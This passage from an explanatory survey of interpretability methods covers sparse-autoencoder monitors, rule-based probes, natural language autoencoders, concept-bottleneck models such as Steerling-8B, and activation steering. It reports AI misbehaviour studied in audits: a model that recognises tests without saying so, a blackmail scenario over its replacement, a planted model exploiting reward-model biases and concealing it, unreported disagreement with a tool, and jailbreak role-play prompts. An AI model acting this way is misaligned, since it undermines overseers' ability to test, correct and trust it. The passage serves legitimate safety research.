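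Munigety, an independent researcher, applied the five stages to GPT-2 small, an early language model with 124 million parameters. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". For each of 16 names, an SAE with 1,024 features had at least one feature that was strongly active when that person was the recipient and only weakly active when that person was the giver.

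Removing one of these features lowered the model's preference for the right name from 3.8 by about 0.7 on average, measured in logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). With 15 of them removed at once, the model still chose the right name on 98.4% of prompts. The model used these features but had other ways to reach the answer, so a repair that changed only the "Mary" feature would have little effect.

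As monitors, ten of these features had a perfect AUROC of 1.00, which stayed the same when Munigety changed the places and objects or reworded the whole sentence. But the false positive rate at a fixed threshold rose from 1% to 3% with new places and objects and to 4% with the new wording. As with model updates, AUROC didn't reflect the change. The score was also perfect partly because the test was easy. The negative examples didn't contain the name "Mary", so a text search for it would have separated the two groups just as well.

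Rewording the sentence had a larger effect on what the features did. They stayed strongly active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. A label can therefore still be accurate about when a feature is active but become a worse guide to how the model uses it. Features that looked more specific to one name tended to matter less when removed (correlation −0.56). With only ten features, a correlation this strong would appear by chance about 9% of the time, so it is only a reason for caution about ranking features by how specific they look.

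### Rules made of a few features

Even with good labels, a person can't easily follow a probe that adds up 200 or 2,000 weighted features. The Boolean circuits in *GateWatch* replace the sum with a short rule. Its software records three yes-or-no facts about each feature in a text: whether it was active at the last token, at any token, or at two or more tokens. It then ranks these facts by how unevenly they occur in the two classes:

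r = |P(yes | positive) − P(yes | negative)|

The software builds rules from the highest-ranked facts using the operations AND, OR, NOT and XOR (exactly one of two is true). It can do this by searching through possible formulas, by training a network of logic gates, or by converting an ordinary linear classifier into gates with tools from chip design and then pruning the result. It keeps the rule that is most accurate on validation data within a size limit, such as five gates.

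For example, a spam rule might be "an offer appears anywhere AND the last token is not a name". It would flag "Get your free prize" and pass "Thanks, John". An engineer who saw it pass "Free prize inside, John" would know to change the condition about the last token.

Such short rules are less accurate on average than probes. In 24 classification tasks on Gemma 2 9B, rules with up to five gates averaged 80.49% accuracy, compared with 81.66% for probes that could use all the features of one SAE and 83.84% for the best probes on raw activations. The rules scored lower even though they could use every token and all 42 layers, while the probes read only the last token at layer 20. With the same restricted access, the rules fell 7.64 points behind the SAE probes. The rule that identifies five-star reviews with 95.49% accuracy is one of the best, and it beat the strongest earlier probe on that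 task, which reached 89.65%.

The loss depends on the task. On 13 tasks where the answer depends mostly on which topics or emotions appear, such as spam and sentiment, the rules did 2.57 points better than the SAE probes. On 11 tasks about relations, such as whether one sentence follows from another, they did 5.58 points worse. Many agent faults are relational. A monitor has to compare an action with the user's instructions to recognize that the action contradicts them.

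Short rules also discard information. In a task on sad tweets, when the software kept only eight facts per tweet, 95% of the tweets matched a tweet with the opposite label on all eight, so no rule based on those facts could separate them. With 128 facts the share fell to 0.2%, but a rule using that many would be hard to read.

An exact rule may still be hard to understand if its labels are poor. One circuit predicts whether a sentence answers a question, and its input labels include intellectual property, social activism and emergency terminology. The labels may be wrong, or the rule may rely on an accident of the data set. These odd labels at least make an engineer suspicious, which a raw probe with the same flaw might not. *GateWatch* doesn't test whether people work better with such rules than with a list of a probe's largest weights, and its accuracy figures come from fixed data sets,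 not live traffic.

### Descriptions in ordinary language

An SAE can describe an activation only with the features in its dictionary. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method developed at Anthropic that trains a language model to describe activations in free text instead. The method uses two models, both made from the model under study.

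The activation verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The activation reconstructor reads only these paragraphs and tries to reproduce the original list of numbers. If V is the verbalizer and R the reconstructor, training minimizes the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

over many activations h. The text is the only link between the two models, so a description that omits something important about the activation usually leads to a worse reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a closer match.

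Training from scratch doesn't work, because the verbalizer has never received an activation as input and so writes nonsense. The researchers began by training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. They measured progress by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it is exact. The fraction was 0.3 to 0.4 after this initial training and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end. Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, a shorter account of the work, notes that the descriptions also became more informative as the reconstructions improved.

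The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code that hides information in odd word choices. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

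More seriously, the verbalizer often invents details about the text that the model was reading. For a passage on Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the passage didn't mention. The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Claims were more likely to be right if they described the general theme rather than a specific detail, or if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and give little weight to any single detail.

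They could measure these errors only for claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. Claims about what the model believes or intends can't be checked this way. The verbalizer is a language model, so it might infer something plausible that the activation doesn't contain. It might also be unable to put some of the activation's content into words. The choice of layer also matters, because information present at one layer may be missing at another.

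The verbalizer needs too much compute to run on all live traffic. It writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. An operator could use the verbalizer on a few selected transcripts after a monitor that needs less compute has flagged them.

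### Signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, partly to find out whether the model recognized that it was being tested. If a model behaves better in a test than in ordinary use, the test results overstate how safe the deployed system is. Auditors usually look for signs of this recognition in what the model writes, but a model may recognize a test without mentioning it.

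In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test. But one description of its activations reads "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more systematically, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated a description for each token, and had another model judge whether any of the descriptions mentioned a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 of these judgements by hand and agreed with 97% of them. They applied the procedure to 16 evaluations. In ten, more than 5% of transcripts showed signs of test recognition, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. The blog post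 *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports such signs in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems.

Among 50 transcripts of real programming work inside Anthropic, the method flagged two, or 4%, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers use this as an estimate of the background rate. The rate is sensitive to rare errors, because the method flags a transcript if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If only 0.08% of descriptions wrongly mentioned a test, and the errors were independent, the method would flag about 4% of transcripts.

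Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. They rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, and measured test recognition fell or stayed the same in all 11, though some differences were within the margin of error. They also edited the model's activations towards or away from test recognition, and the measure rose or fell accordingly. These checks make it unlikely that the descriptions are entirely made up.

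The percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't give the probability that the model believes it is in a test. In the blackmail evaluation, the method found fewer signs of recognition than appeared in the model's own writing, apparently because the 50 random tokens often missed the short passage where the model mentioned being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards, might detect the same thing.

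### Tracing a fault to training data

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. This was noticeable without a probe, but its cause wasn't clear from the behaviour alone.

The researchers generated descriptions for one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian. The descriptions presented the user as a Russian speaker well before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue, appeared in the prompt. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then counted the names of languages in the descriptions for five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The name of the reply's language appeared persistently long before the reply began, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. If the verbalizer had been naming languages at random, the counts would not have matched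 the replies so well.

Training seemed to have taught the model to search English prompts for signs of the user's native language. This could happen by accident if foreign-language prompts were translated into English but their replies were not. The researchers searched the training data and found such pairs.

Their account ends with the cause and reports no repair or retest. To fix the fault, engineers would have to remove the mismatched examples or translate the replies, then retrain a version of the model that had not been trained on the faulty data. They would then rerun the original prompts along with new ones and count the replies in the wrong language. Counting mentions of Russian in the descriptions wouldn't be enough, because the fault is in the reply. The retest should also include prompts written in Russian, since a crude repair might stop the model from answering those in Russian.

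In another case from the audit, the researchers checked one readout against another. They asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the right answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributed to an output, supported this explanation. In the graph, the tool's result and the earlier answer pushed the output in different directions, and the earlier answer had the stronger effect.

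The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict and had not planned to deceive. That reading is plausible, but it depends on when a few phrases appeared in descriptions from a tool known to invent details. To fix the fault, engineers would have to train the model to report when it disagrees with a tool it uses, since making that tool more accurate would only make disagreements rarer.

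### Whether readouts make debugging faster

Measuring how much time a readout saves requires comparing investigations with and without it. A successful case isn't enough, because an engineer who saw Russian replies to English prompts might have thought of mismatched training examples without the readout.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with AI agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in place of engineers. The agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted fault. Its developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the reward models that companies use to score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because a preference for chocolate was one of the listed biases.

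An agent succeeded if it discovered the root cause, which was that the model knew of these biases and exploited them. The researchers let all agents talk to the model and varied the agents' other tools. The table shows how natural language autoencoders (NLAs) and SAEs affected the results.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause | No reliable improvement |
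| All stages of training | More agents succeeded | No reliable improvement |
| Only the first stage, which contains the invented study | No benefit | No reliable improvement |

The last row shows how much the benefit depends on what else an investigator has. Agents with only the first-stage data often searched it for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. Agents with all the data did worse, because they expected the fault to come from later training and mostly searched there. The readout was most helpful when it made up for missing data or a wrong guess about where to look. It mainly helped agents connect a behaviour they had already noticed with its cause, and didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

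The SAE probably did poorly because the researchers trained it on general text that didn't include the invented study, and its dictionary had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of a reward-model bias. The NLA's training text didn't include the study either, but its two models began as copies of the faulty model and so already contained some information about the study.

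Some features of the test favoured the NLA. The researchers applied it at a layer where earlier work had already located the relevant information, and an NLA trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models. An engineer with an unfamiliar fault would have to guess the layer or train several NLAs. The researchers also changed an earlier study's marking scheme to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. The change was justified because the old scheme undervalued such evidence, but it makes success easier for agents with a readout.

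The comparison measures whether agents find one planted fault. None of the results from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Tatsat and Shater, Munigety or *GateWatch* measures how long engineers take to debug production faults. A direct test would randomly assign real incidents to engineers with and without a readout, and compare how long each group took to confirm a cause. It would also have to count false leads, because an engineer who follows an invented detail could lose more time than a good description saves.

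Even a very good readout would shorten only part of the delay, because engineers start looking for a cause only after they notice a failure. Some failures in Wu's agent system went unnoticed for weeks.

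## Models that predict through named concepts

Researchers fitted readouts to the models in these investigations after training, so engineers had to test separately whether a model used what its readout named. Another approach is to design a model that computes its prediction from named quantities. A person can check a small model of this kind completely. Larger ones also need channels for unnamed information, and the names become less useful as more of the prediction depends on those channels.

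### Additive models and the asthma case

An additive model computes a separate score for each input and adds up the scores:

total = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Each function can have any shape but depends on only one input, so a person can plot it as a curve. Some versions add functions of two inputs, which a person can view as heatmaps.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) fitted such a model to hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The model learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their death rate. But a hospital that used the model to decide who could go home might have denied patients with asthma that treatment.

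Researchers had met the same pattern in the 1990s, when a simple system that produced readable rules learned the asthma rule. A neural network was the most accurate model of the data, but they decided against using it on patients because nobody could tell which other rules of this kind it contained.

In an additive model, a doctor can see the fault and an engineer can remove it. Suppose a patient's total is −2.0 (the constant) + 0.9 (age) + 0.4 (blood pressure) − 0.6 (asthma) = −1.3, which the sigmoid converts to a 21% risk. Setting the asthma term to zero raises the total to −0.7 and the risk to 33%, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. This may not remove the whole pattern, though, because part of it could remain in the term for another input, such as asthma medication. Zero also isn't the true effect of asthma on an untreated patient, which can't be determined from the records.

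Additive models suit tables of data, where each column has a fixed meaning, but not images or text, where a single pixel or word means little without its surroundings.

### The concept bottleneck

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh and colleagues dealt with this by having a neural network convert the input into named concepts first. A second, often much simpler, function then predicts the label from the concepts alone:

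input x → concepts c → label y

For a knee X-ray, the concepts might include bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the label might be the severity of arthritis. People have to label the concepts in the training images as well as the final grade, because training minimizes two losses together:

loss = label loss + λ × concept loss

The concept loss penalizes wrong concepts, and λ sets how much they matter compared with a wrong final label.

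A person can correct such a model while using it. Suppose it computes severity as 1 + 2 × spurs + 1 × narrowing, and gives an X-ray 0.2 for spurs and 0.7 for narrowing, so the severity is 2.1. A radiologist who sees clear spurs can change the 0.2 to 1.0, which raises the severity to 3.7 without retraining.

The correction works as intended only if the spur score carries information about spurs alone. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) described how other information can get in, a problem called concept leakage. A concept score can take any value between 0 and 1, so it can carry more information than a yes or no. If patients at one hospital tend to have more severe arthritis, the network could score their spurs at 0.84 and identical spurs at another hospital at 0.81, and the second function could learn to use the difference. A radiologist would read both scores as "spurs present". Correcting them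 to 1.0 would erase the hidden information and might make the prediction worse.

Leakage is most likely when the named concepts leave out something that helps predict the label. Koh and colleagues could prevent the second function from learning to use leaked information by training it only on the true concept labels. But a function trained this way doesn't learn to handle the first network's mistakes, which will be present in its inputs when the model is used. Later designs instead added a channel of unnamed concepts to carry the missing information. Language models need such a channel because no list of concepts covers everything that affects the next word.

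### How Steerling-8B works

Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, applied this design to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The company's June 2026 technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describes the model and its training.

#### Naming the concepts

The researchers first needed concept labels for more than a trillion tokens of text. They split a sample of 6.6 million documents into 44 million short chunks and had a language model tag each chunk with phrases describing its content and style. Software grouped the 14 million different phrases into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. A language model named the rest and merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts. They then trained a smaller model to assign these concepts and used it to label all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

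Nearly all the concepts are topics, such as "Investing and Capital Markets". About 80 describe tone, 38 refer to demographic groups, and only eight concern alignment. The labels are approximate. Another language model rated how well the assigned concepts fit chunks that the smaller model had not trained on. The average rating was 2.94, on a scale where 2 means a weak or tangential connection and 3 a moderate one.

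#### Splitting the last activation

Steerling-8B has an ordinary stack of transformer layers, which produces a final activation h for each token. A concept module between the last layer and the output splits h into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

A small network estimates from h how active each named concept is, from 0 to 1. The known part, k̂, is the sum of the named concepts' learned directions, each multiplied by that concept's estimated activity. The unknown part, û, is computed the same way from 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model develops during training. The residual, ε, is what remains of h after subtracting k̂ and û. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

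The output layer multiplies h̄ by a list of weights W for each possible next token. Multiplying a sum gives the same result as multiplying its parts and adding them, so the token's logit splits exactly:

logit = k̂·W + û·W + ε·W

Each of the first two terms splits further into one contribution per concept.

#### Training the parts to do different work

Training combines four losses, one of which rewards correct text prediction. Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. It learns by filling in masked tokens and generates text in blocks of 64, so that it can fill in several tokens at once.

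Another loss rewards correct concepts. The labels show that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which token, so the loss uses the probability that it occurs at least once:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − kₙ)

If a concept's activity at three tokens is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, P is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 0.93, so one clear occurrence is enough to satisfy the label.

The remaining losses train the unknown part to supply what the named concepts leave out and penalize linear correlation between the two. The researchers also removed the residual at random during training so that the model would rely on it less.

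To limit leakage, the researchers replaced the model's own concept estimates with the true labels during training, always at first and then half the time. In a smaller test model, they had a language model rate how well each concept's direction matched its name. The rating stalled near 2.6 out of 5 when they phased out the true labels early in training, compared with about 3.7 otherwise. For Steerling-8B, they phased out the true labels only in the final stage of training, and the rating ended at 3.77. However, the rating is based on the tokens a concept's direction promotes, so it would not reveal extra information in how strongly the concept is active.

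#### Tracing an answer

An engineer can ask for three kinds of attribution for any chunk of output. One of these, concept attribution, adds up each concept's contributions to the tokens in the chunk. In an example about putting all one's savings into one stock, the leading concepts included "Risk and Danger", "Retail Speculative Trading" and "Second-Person Address".

The input attribution estimates how much each word of the prompt affected the logit. The method starts with the mask in place of the word, moves in small steps to the real word, and adds up the effect along the way. The mask is a sensible starting point because masked words appeared throughout the model's training, whereas most language models aren't trained on blank inputs.

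The training-data attribution retrieves passages that resemble the output. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the February post that announced the model's release, presented these passages as the data that "drove the output". The June report does not claim that they influenced it, and requires only that the model represent them as similar to the output. Even this is not guaranteed, because a different model encoded the stored passages, and a small extra network translates between the two models' representations. A retrieved passage is therefore a lead for an engineer who suspects bad training data, but only retraining the model without that passage could confirm the suspicion.

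### What an exact sum proves

Suppose the logit for one token is 2.4, made up as follows:

| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| First named concept | +1.8 |
| Second named concept | −0.5 |
| Unnamed concepts | +0.9 |
| Residual | +0.2 |
| Total | 2.4 |

Removing the first concept, with everything else held fixed, leaves exactly 0.6. An engineer knows this without running the model again.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* sets five conditions for a faithful attribution:

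| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables are part of the computation that produces the output |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of an edit before anyone makes it |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the edited state |
| Interpretation | The description matches what the variable encodes |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a set share of the prediction, and the unexplained remainder is reported |

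The exact sum satisfies agreement for edits to the sum itself. It isn't evidence of interpretation or coverage, because the residual makes the total correct whatever the other terms are. If engineers replaced the learned concepts with random directions, the contributions might become +0.7, −1.1 and +0.3. The residual would then be 2.5, and the total would still be 2.4. A sparse autoencoder fitted to the same activation would also give an exact sum if engineers added its reconstruction error as a separate term.

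For the same reason, the concept module is less clearly native to the model than it looks. With the residual included, h̄ is identical to h, according to an appendix to the June report. An engineer could therefore delete the module from the finished model, send h straight to the output layer and get the same answers the model gives when no concepts are edited. By the test that Gao, Meng and colleagues apply to probes, it is doubtful whether the module is a native part of the finished model. It differs from a probe in its role in training, where the true labels and the missing residuals pushed the model to form activations that the concepts can describe.

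Coverage is thus the condition that gives the sum its meaning. The researchers measure it by comparing the sizes of the three parts:

coverage = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

In the example, the known part is 1.8 − 0.5 = 1.3, so coverage is 2.2/2.4, or 92%. The named concepts alone account for 1.3/2.4, or 54%. Coverage would still be 92% if the named concepts contributed nothing and the unnamed ones contributed 2.2. Steerling-8B's average coverage of 87.6% therefore doesn't show how much of its output the named concepts account for.

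A concept can also add a lot to a token's logit but make little difference to which token the model picks. Suppose the only rival token has a logit of 1.0, so the first token has a probability of 80%. If the first concept also adds 1.6 to the rival, removing it leaves logits of 0.6 and −0.6, and the probability falls only to 77%. If the concept adds nothing to the rival, removing it lowers the probability to 40%. To explain the model's choice, an engineer has to compare a concept's contributions to the competing tokens' logits.

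### Whether the names match the computation

All the computation that lets Steerling-8B answer a question happens before the concept module, in 32 layers with no named variables. Those layers might compute a conclusion in a way that has little to do with the concepts they activate at the end. For example, if the model advises against buying a stock, the "Risk and Danger" concept may only have made the word "risk" more likely, after layers much earlier in the model had determined the advice.

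The company answers that an exact linear path connects the concepts to the output, so their effect doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. This is a good response to the complaint that the concepts might not affect the output, but it doesn't explain why a concept became active, which an engineer usually needs to know to fix a fault. In the asthma case, a doctor could trace the low risk score to the patient's asthma because asthma was an input. When a concept is computed from raw text, the equivalent mistake could be hidden in the layers that compute it. The researchers accept this limit and describe inherent interpretability as a guarantee about specific attributions, not about every neuron or attention head.

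They tested the names themselves in a human study. Nine people saw lists of words that were unusually common in text labelled with each of 100 concepts. They judged 55% of the lists to form a recognizable concept, 27% to be borderline and 17% to be incoherent. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
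|---|---|
| The automatic labelling system | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The automatic names are clearly no worse than human ones. But the word lists came from labelled text, not from Steerling-8B's activations, so the study shows that the names suit the training labels, not whether the model's variables follow those labels. Guide Labs reports an AUROC of 96.2% for detecting the known concepts in new text, which is strong evidence that the variables largely do. Leakage is still possible, because a variable can track its label closely and also carry other information. The June report gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender.

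### The cost in capability

The concept module accounts for about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. That share shrinks as the rest of the model grows, but only if the number of concepts stays the same, and the company hopes to reach millions. Each named concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers. Without compression, a million of them would take 8.2 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now.

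#### Comparison with other open models

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 6 percentage points below the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size. According to the company, those models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
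| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

These results show that a model with a concept module can be useful, but not how much the module reduces performance, because the models also differ in training data, training method and the amount of computing used. Steerling-8B also had a setback unrelated to interpretability. Its developers masked too much of the text late in the main training run, and its MMLU score fell by about a quarter from its peak. Training on another 150 billion tokens reversed the decline. All the comparison models perform well below the leading systems of 2026.

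#### Twins with and without the module

A better test is to train pairs of models that differ only in the module. The researchers did this for diffusion models and for ordinary models that predict one token at a time, using the same data throughout. At each of four computing budgets they trained several sizes of model and estimated the lowest achievable loss on new text. They then fitted the formula

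loss = a × Cᵅ

where C is the amount of computing. A more negative α means that the model gains more from extra computing.

| Model type | α without module | α with module | Fall in loss from ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | −0.060 | −0.070 | 13% without, 15% with |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 | 11% without, 15% with |

The researchers conclude that interpretability lowers performance by a small, fixed amount at every scale. Their figures show that the penalty doesn't grow, but they are weaker evidence that it stays fixed, because extrapolating them implies that models with the module will eventually overtake those without it. The researchers attribute the steeper improvement of models with the module to a handicap at small sizes, since the module makes up 89% of the smallest model's parameters. The fitted slopes therefore partly measure how fast this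 handicap disappears as models grow.

The computing budgets of the paired models also overlap across only one order of magnitude, from about 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ operations. The report says the study covers three orders of magnitude, but that is true only if it includes Steerling-8B, which has no paired counterpart. As a check, the researchers used the small models to predict Steerling-8B's loss. They predicted 2.61 and measured 2.72, so the model gave the correct tokens about 10% less probability than expected.

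The report also claims that models become more interpretable as they grow. All four of its measures improved with more computing, including coverage and the match between directions and names. Coverage in Steerling-8B was 87.6%, somewhat lower than the 91.9% predicted from the small models.

#### The price of leaving out the residual

How much the concept module reduces performance depends heavily on whether the model has a residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described an earlier version that sent only the known and unknown parts to the output, and reported that models with and without the module performed almost equally well at three sizes. The June report, however, found that leaving out the residual hurt performance. A model of about 1.5 billion parameters with no residual levelled off at about 31% on HellaSwag, a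 test of choosing the most plausible ending from four, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so leaving out the residual removed nearly half of the model's improvement over guessing.

Removing the residual from the finished Steerling-8B did much less harm; Guide Labs reports only a small effect on several benchmarks. A model may need the residual more during training than afterwards. An operator who wants every prediction to pass through listed concepts may therefore do better to run the finished model without its residual, although most of those concepts would still have no names.

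### Making the whole computation sparse

OpenAI has tried to make the earlier layers readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), its researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each unit connects to only a few others. They then removed every part the model didn't need for a given task. The remaining circuit was often small enough to follow by hand.

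One circuit closes a quotation in Python code with the same kind of mark that opened it. An early layer detects a quotation mark and records whether it is single or double. A later attention step finds that mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. This explains the computation from input to output, which Steerling-8B's concept attribution doesn't do. But nobody names the parts in advance, so a researcher has to work out what each circuit does.

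OpenAI's researchers estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, which rules out using the method in large products for now. A concept module adds only a few percent to the computing needed for a model of Steerling-8B's size.

Other language models with concept bottlenecks have used much shorter lists. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT propose concepts for particular tasks, such as judging reviews or sorting news stories. A short list is easier for a person to check, and a classifier with a narrow purpose has less need for unnamed channels.

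### Use and robustness

Additive models are well established for tabular data, and free software such as Microsoft's InterpretML can fit them. Sparse transformers are still research models. Steerling-8B is between the two. The company released the base model's weights and code in February 2026, so outsiders can repeat its measurements, but all the results given here are the company's own, and its publications describe no product that relies on the model.

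The evidence on robustness comes mainly from small image classifiers. Koh and colleagues trained models to identify birds, then tested them on photographs with changed backgrounds. Concept bottlenecks made fewer mistakes than an ordinary network, presumably because concepts such as wing colour don't depend on the scenery. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (2023), Sinha and colleagues found that an attacker could make tiny changes to an image that altered the concepts but not the final label. A person checking the concepts would then see a false explanation for the label.

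Neither result applies directly to a language model with a residual and three unnamed concepts for every named one. The June report tests Steerling-8B on ordinary benchmarks and measures how well its concepts work on ordinary text. It does not test the model against jailbreaks or the concepts under distribution shift. The choice of concepts would also limit their use as a safeguard. A concept for a topic such as explosives could be equally active for a chemistry lesson and a request for help building a bomb. To tell them apart, an operator would have to add concepts for intent or combine the model with a probe trained on harmful requests.

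## Correcting behaviour by editing internal state

When a probe or a named concept indicates that a reply is going wrong, an operator can block the reply. Engineers can also try to get a better reply by editing the model's activations while it runs, which is called steering. Steering needs very little computing, but it works only if the edited direction affects what the model does. A monitor can be accurate even if the direction it reads has no such effect.

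### Four kinds of edit

The basic edit adds a multiple of a direction to an activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is a direction of length 1, and α sets the strength. Engineers often compute v as a difference in means, as Goodfire did for reward hacking. A negative α pushes the activation in the opposite direction. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) reports that directions trained to make Gemma models write about a concept could also suppress that concept when researchers reversed the sign of α.

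The dot product h·v, called the projection, measures how far the activation extends along the direction. Engineers can remove the direction entirely by subtracting this amount:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

A cap acts only on activations beyond a limit. With a lower limit τ, the formula is

h′ = h + max(τ − h·v, 0)·v

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) points towards helpful, harmless replies. An ordinary reply has the activation (5.0, 2.5), whose projection onto v is 5.0. A reply that is going wrong has the activation (2.0, −1.0), whose projection is 0.4.

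| Edit | Projection of the ordinary reply | Projection of the reply going wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Add 2v to everything | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Remove the direction | 0 | 0 |
| Cap with a lower limit of 3 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

The always-on edit changes the ordinary reply as much as the bad one, while the cap changes only the bad one, by 2.6.

In a model with a concept bottleneck, engineers can remove a named concept's contribution to the output by setting that concept to zero. The software has to keep the residual, the part of the internal state that the concepts leave out, at the value it had before the edit. Recalculating the residual afterwards would put back exactly what the edit had removed. Even a correct edit leaves in place any information about the same topic that is in the unnamed concepts or the residual.

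### Keeping a model in its assistant role

In 2025, Anthropic used persona vectors to apply the basic edit to character traits, such as a tendency to flatter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a written description of the trait. Software uses the description to produce replies with and without the trait, and the persona vector is the difference in mean activations between the two groups. Subtracting a multiple of the vector suppresses the trait, which can help if fine-tuning has introduced it by accident.

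In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in models' activations that represents the assistant role as a whole. They had three open models answer the same questions as themselves and in 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, then subtracted the average role-playing activation from the average ordinary one to get the Assistant Axis. In simulated conversations, the models' projections on this axis stayed high during coding and writing tasks but fell when the user was distressed or pressed the model about its own consciousness. Models with a lower projection on one turn tended to give more harmful answers on the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

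The researchers then set a lower limit on the projection in eight layers of Qwen3 32B and 16 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. They tested this limit on 1,100 prompts that combined a harmful question with an instruction to play a character who would answer it. The limit reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

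Without a cap, such prompts produced harmful answers in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, so more than a quarter would still succeed after a 60% reduction. Lu and colleagues also chose the layers and the limit by comparing results on these same tests, so the cap would probably work somewhat less well on new prompts.

A cap can lead a model to give a helpful reply where blocking would leave the user with none. In one conversation, Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the user's messages with the cap on, the model identified signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people.

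#### One limit for every language

Lu and colleagues set their limit at about the projection of the average ordinary reply, so it acts more often than the one in the example. It probably edits a large share of normal text, though mostly by small amounts. The benchmark results suggest that this does little harm in English.

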